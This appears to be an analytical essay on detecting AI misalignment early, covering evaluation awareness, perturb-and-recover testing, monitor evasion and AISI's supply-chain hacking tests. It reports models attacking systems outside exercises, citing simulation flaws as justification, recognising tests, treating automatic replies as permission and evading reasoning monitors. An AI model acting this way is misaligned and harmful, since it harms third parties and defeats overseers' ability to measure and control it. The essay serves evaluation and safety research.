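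Evaluation awareness can produce a trend in test results even when a model's dispositions have not changed. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20 per cent of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 8 per cent. If a later version recognises 80 per cent of them, the measured rate falls to 2 per cent, although the model misbehaves just as often in real use.

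*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could distinguish evaluations from real use. By September 2026, the problem of models recognising evaluations had complicated one of AISI's main results. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's models in hacking exercises in which another language model simulated all the computers and people.

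GPT-6 Astra correctly pointed out some flaws in the simulation, and sometimes gave them as its reason for attacking targets outside the exercise. It appeared to point out such flaws more often than two earlier models. Recognising the test may have made the behaviour worse here, so evaluators can't assume that tests always underestimate how often it occurs.

They can't rely on the model's explanation either. GPT-6 Astra once called a string of characters fake because it was one character too short, but the length was correct. It also described the same targets as real at some points in a run and as simulated at others. Souly and colleagues think the model may have used the simulation to justify attacks that had another cause.

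The perturb-and-recover test is partly protected from this problem because it compares two copies of the same model. Suppose a dose of contrary training raises one copy's true rate of misbehaviour from 2 to 8 per cent, while the other stays at 2 per cent. If both copies recognise half the tests and behave well in those, the measured rates are 4 and 1 per cent. Both are half the true rate, but the gap between them in log-odds is 1.42 instead of 1.45, so the estimated recovery rate would barely change. This protection fails if the dose changes how often a copy recognises a test, and the method cannot measure recovery at all if the model recognises every test.

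### Training against the signal

A signal can also stop working because developers try to improve it. If they rewarded fast recovery during training, they might get it without making the model more stable. A higher learning rate, for instance, would have this effect. Training could also make the measured behaviour recover quickly while a related, unmeasured behaviour becomes less stable.

Discarding runs that set off an alarm is less risky than adjusting the training until the alarm stops. Suppose 10 per cent of runs are dangerous, and the alarm flags 80 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the others. Among runs with no alarm, 2.4 per cent are dangerous. This figure stays the same however many runs the developer discards, provided each new run is an independent attempt with the same method. If the developer keeps changing the method until the alarm stops, the alarm may no longer catch 80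 per cent of dangerous runs.

OpenAI reports in its system card for Astra that models of this class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, so a model can keep a monitored signal from reflecting its behaviour. The evidence comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the models to evade the monitors, so it doesn't show that training against a monitor has the same effect. But it supports the recommendation in OpenAI's safety overview to develop audits that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

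Developers could reduce the risk by using the recovery rate only to decide when to stop and investigate, never as a training target. They could also look at a second signal only in a final check, so that earlier decisions would not have selected for models that pass it.

### Are the checkpoints close enough?

Within one training run, the third premise is often true, since a developer can save the model after every step. Saving every step may still not be enough if misalignment develops in a few dozen steps or, when all the weights are free to change, in the first step.

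Lowering the learning rate spreads the change over more steps, but it slows recovery by about the same factor, so the model goes through about as many recovery times before the change. Raising the share of harmful examples more slowly gives it more. In the invented fine-tuning run described earlier, the recovery rate at step 600 was 0.05 per step, so the recovery time was 20 steps. If the rule of thumb from the simulations by Clarke and colleagues also applied to AI training, the share of harmful examples would have to change over at least 200 steps for the slowing to be measurable.

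Unlike climate scientists, AI developers can also repeat each disturbance on fresh copies. If the errors are independent, averaging over 100 disturbed copies cuts the random error in the estimated recovery rate tenfold. Developers can practise on small models in which they cause the transition themselves, much as NASA built a small wing that was meant to flutter.

A signal that works on small models may fail on a larger one, as Nghiem and colleagues' monitor did. Tests on small models would still show whether recovery ever slows before a disposition changes, which is the first thing to find out.

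### Behaviour rates across model versions

The third premise is much weaker for successive finished models. Between versions, a developer may change the size, the data, the training method and the safety training at once, so there is no single control parameter to plot.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat in hacking exercises, but more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training strongly affect this behaviour. If a developer makes a new model by training an old one further, the checkpoints in between form a path from the old model to the new one, but outside testers who receive only the finished versions can't measure those checkpoints.

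Developers and institutes therefore act mainly on the measured rate of a behaviour. In the supply-chain test, AISI gave each model a difficult hacking exercise with named target networks. In most scenarios, the model started from a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks and ran each scenario five times.

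In the most severe outcome, a model tried, without being asked, to deliver malicious code to an open-source project outside the exercise. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2 per cent. GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios.

The two higher rates show that the newer model attacked more often in this test, but they don't show a threshold. The log-odds of an attack rose by 1.8 between those two models. If they had risen by the same amount from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 would have had an attack rate of about 1.1 per cent, and a test of 50 runs would more often than not have recorded no attacks. The results therefore fit a steady increase and a sudden jump equally well. None of the three rates shows how quickly a model would return to its usual behaviour after a disturbance.

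Part of the increase may come from greater skill. Many runs ended while the model was still failing to open a fake account. If two models each tried to attack in 30 per cent of runs, but the older one completed only one attempt in five and the newer one completed them all, their rates would be 6 and 30 per cent even though they were equally disposed to attack. Skill is probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra also took several other kinds of unsanctioned action more often.

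The rate also depends heavily on the instructions. AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten scenarios that had most often triggered the behaviour in GPT-6 Astra in early tests. The most severe outcome then occurred in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. That is a drop of 2.5 in log-odds, larger than the difference between the two models. In the same scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission in 82 per cent of runs and treated an automatic reply as approval in 44 per cent. The rate might have been very different if a human operator had answered "no".

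Tests of different situations can give opposite results. OpenAI reports that, in its own evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, because a model may become more obedient in ordinary work and more aggressive when it is stuck on a hacking task.

Even so, measured behaviour can be reason enough to act. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests because the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work accurately. When an alert revealed agents acting outside one of AISI's exercises, AISI ended all the runs within an hour. A review then found such actions in 10 of 122 runs.

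The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a formal scale for this kind of evidence. It lists seven indicators, including deception and resistance to shutdown, and raises the warning level as they appear first in research, then in isolated incidents in real use, and then repeatedly. The scale could warn of a disaster, but its level rises only after a model has shown the disposition. To warn before the disposition changes, a falling recovery rate would have to appear while the behaviour was still rare.

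### A decisive test

Only an experiment can establish whether recovery slows early enough to give a useful warning. Researchers could fine-tune small models in several hundred runs, designed so that some cross a threshold and others look similar but don't cross it.

| Type of run | Behaviour | Recovery if the theory holds |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of the data rises past a fold | Jumps | Slows before the jump |
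| Harmful share rises but stops just short of the fold | Changes little | Slows, then levels off |
| Training pushes steadily toward the behaviour | Rises smoothly in log-odds | The gap between copies never closes |
| Model learns harmless material equally fast | Stays the same | Stays about as fast |

To know which runs belong in the first row, the researchers would have to hold the harmful share fixed and train from both good and bad starting points, as described earlier. Without this check, they couldn't tell whether a missing signal came from poor measurement or from a change that involved no loss of stability.

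Researchers would use half the runs to choose a signal and an alarm level, and the other half to test them. Before starting the second half, they would publish the alarm rule and the rate of misbehaviour that counts as a change. Someone who didn't know what data each run used would then apply the rule as the checkpoints arrived and record any predicted threshold immediately.

The scoring method that *Detection Is Not Early Warning* used for repetition loops would suit this experiment. The researchers should choose the signal that warns best in the practice runs. Ranking the 27 loop probes this way gave a correlation of 0.94 with how well they warned on new data. Ranking them by the standard classification score gave a correlation of 0.33.

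Nghiem and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, their monitor's alarm came 0.4 training steps early on average, ranging from 10 steps late to 20 steps early. On risky financial advice, the alarm came an average of 10 steps early for a Llama model and 3.3 steps early for a Qwen model, so useful warnings may be possible in some cases.

None of the 12 runs that stayed safe set off an alarm, but 12 runs are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. If the true rate were 22 per cent per run, 12 safe runs would still have a 5 per cent chance of producing no false alarms. With 100 safe runs, a true rate of 3 per cent would give the same chance.

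The signal also has to give better warning than measuring the behaviour directly. Suppose 6 per cent misaligned answers counts as dangerous and the log-odds of a misaligned answer rise by 0.2 per step. The rate then takes about six steps to climb from 2 to 6 per cent, so an ordinary evaluation with its alarm set at 2 per cent would give roughly six steps of warning. The recovery test would need to give a longer lead with the same false-alarm rate and the same amount of computing, which is demanding because the test needs so many answers.

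Runs that stop just short of the fold need a separate score. An alarm in one of these runs correctly signals that the model is close to a threshold, but a developer who acted on it would stop a run that would have stayed safe.

### Flight-test safeguards that would carry over

Even if the recovery rate turns out to be useless as a warning, developers can still borrow other safeguards from flight testing.

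Developers can take small steps by changing one condition at a time, such as the length of a task or the tools a model may use, and testing after each change. Steps that give a model more access to the outside world should be especially small, because a developer can restore an earlier checkpoint if training goes wrong but can't undo an attack on someone else's computer.

Margins are harder to transfer, because AI has no equivalent of airspeed on which to measure 15 per cent. A developer could instead stop at a lower rate of misbehaviour than it considers unacceptable. Stopping at 1 per cent when the limit is 5 per cent leaves a margin of 1.65 in log-odds. This is less than the rise of 1.8 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in AISI's test, so the change from one version to the next could exceed the margin. Testing without safeguards that will be active in real use, as AISI did, adds another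 kind of margin.

Flutter engineers also compare their measurements with an independent calculation and stop if the two diverge. No one can yet calculate a model's dispositions from theory, but a separate team could record forecasts before each test. AISI's wrong forecast for Zero Energy would then be a reason to slow down and find out what the forecasters had misunderstood. A disagreement between a developer's tests and an outside institute's should prompt the same response.

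Finally, developers can set a stopping rule beforehand, as the researchers at Peter Lake did with their limits for cutting off the nutrients. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability in advance. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused some of its work on the model.

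A good rule also specifies who can stop the work and what to do when the data are missing or nobody trusts them. The P-FLEX crew lacked data they trusted when they kept accelerating a damaged drone.
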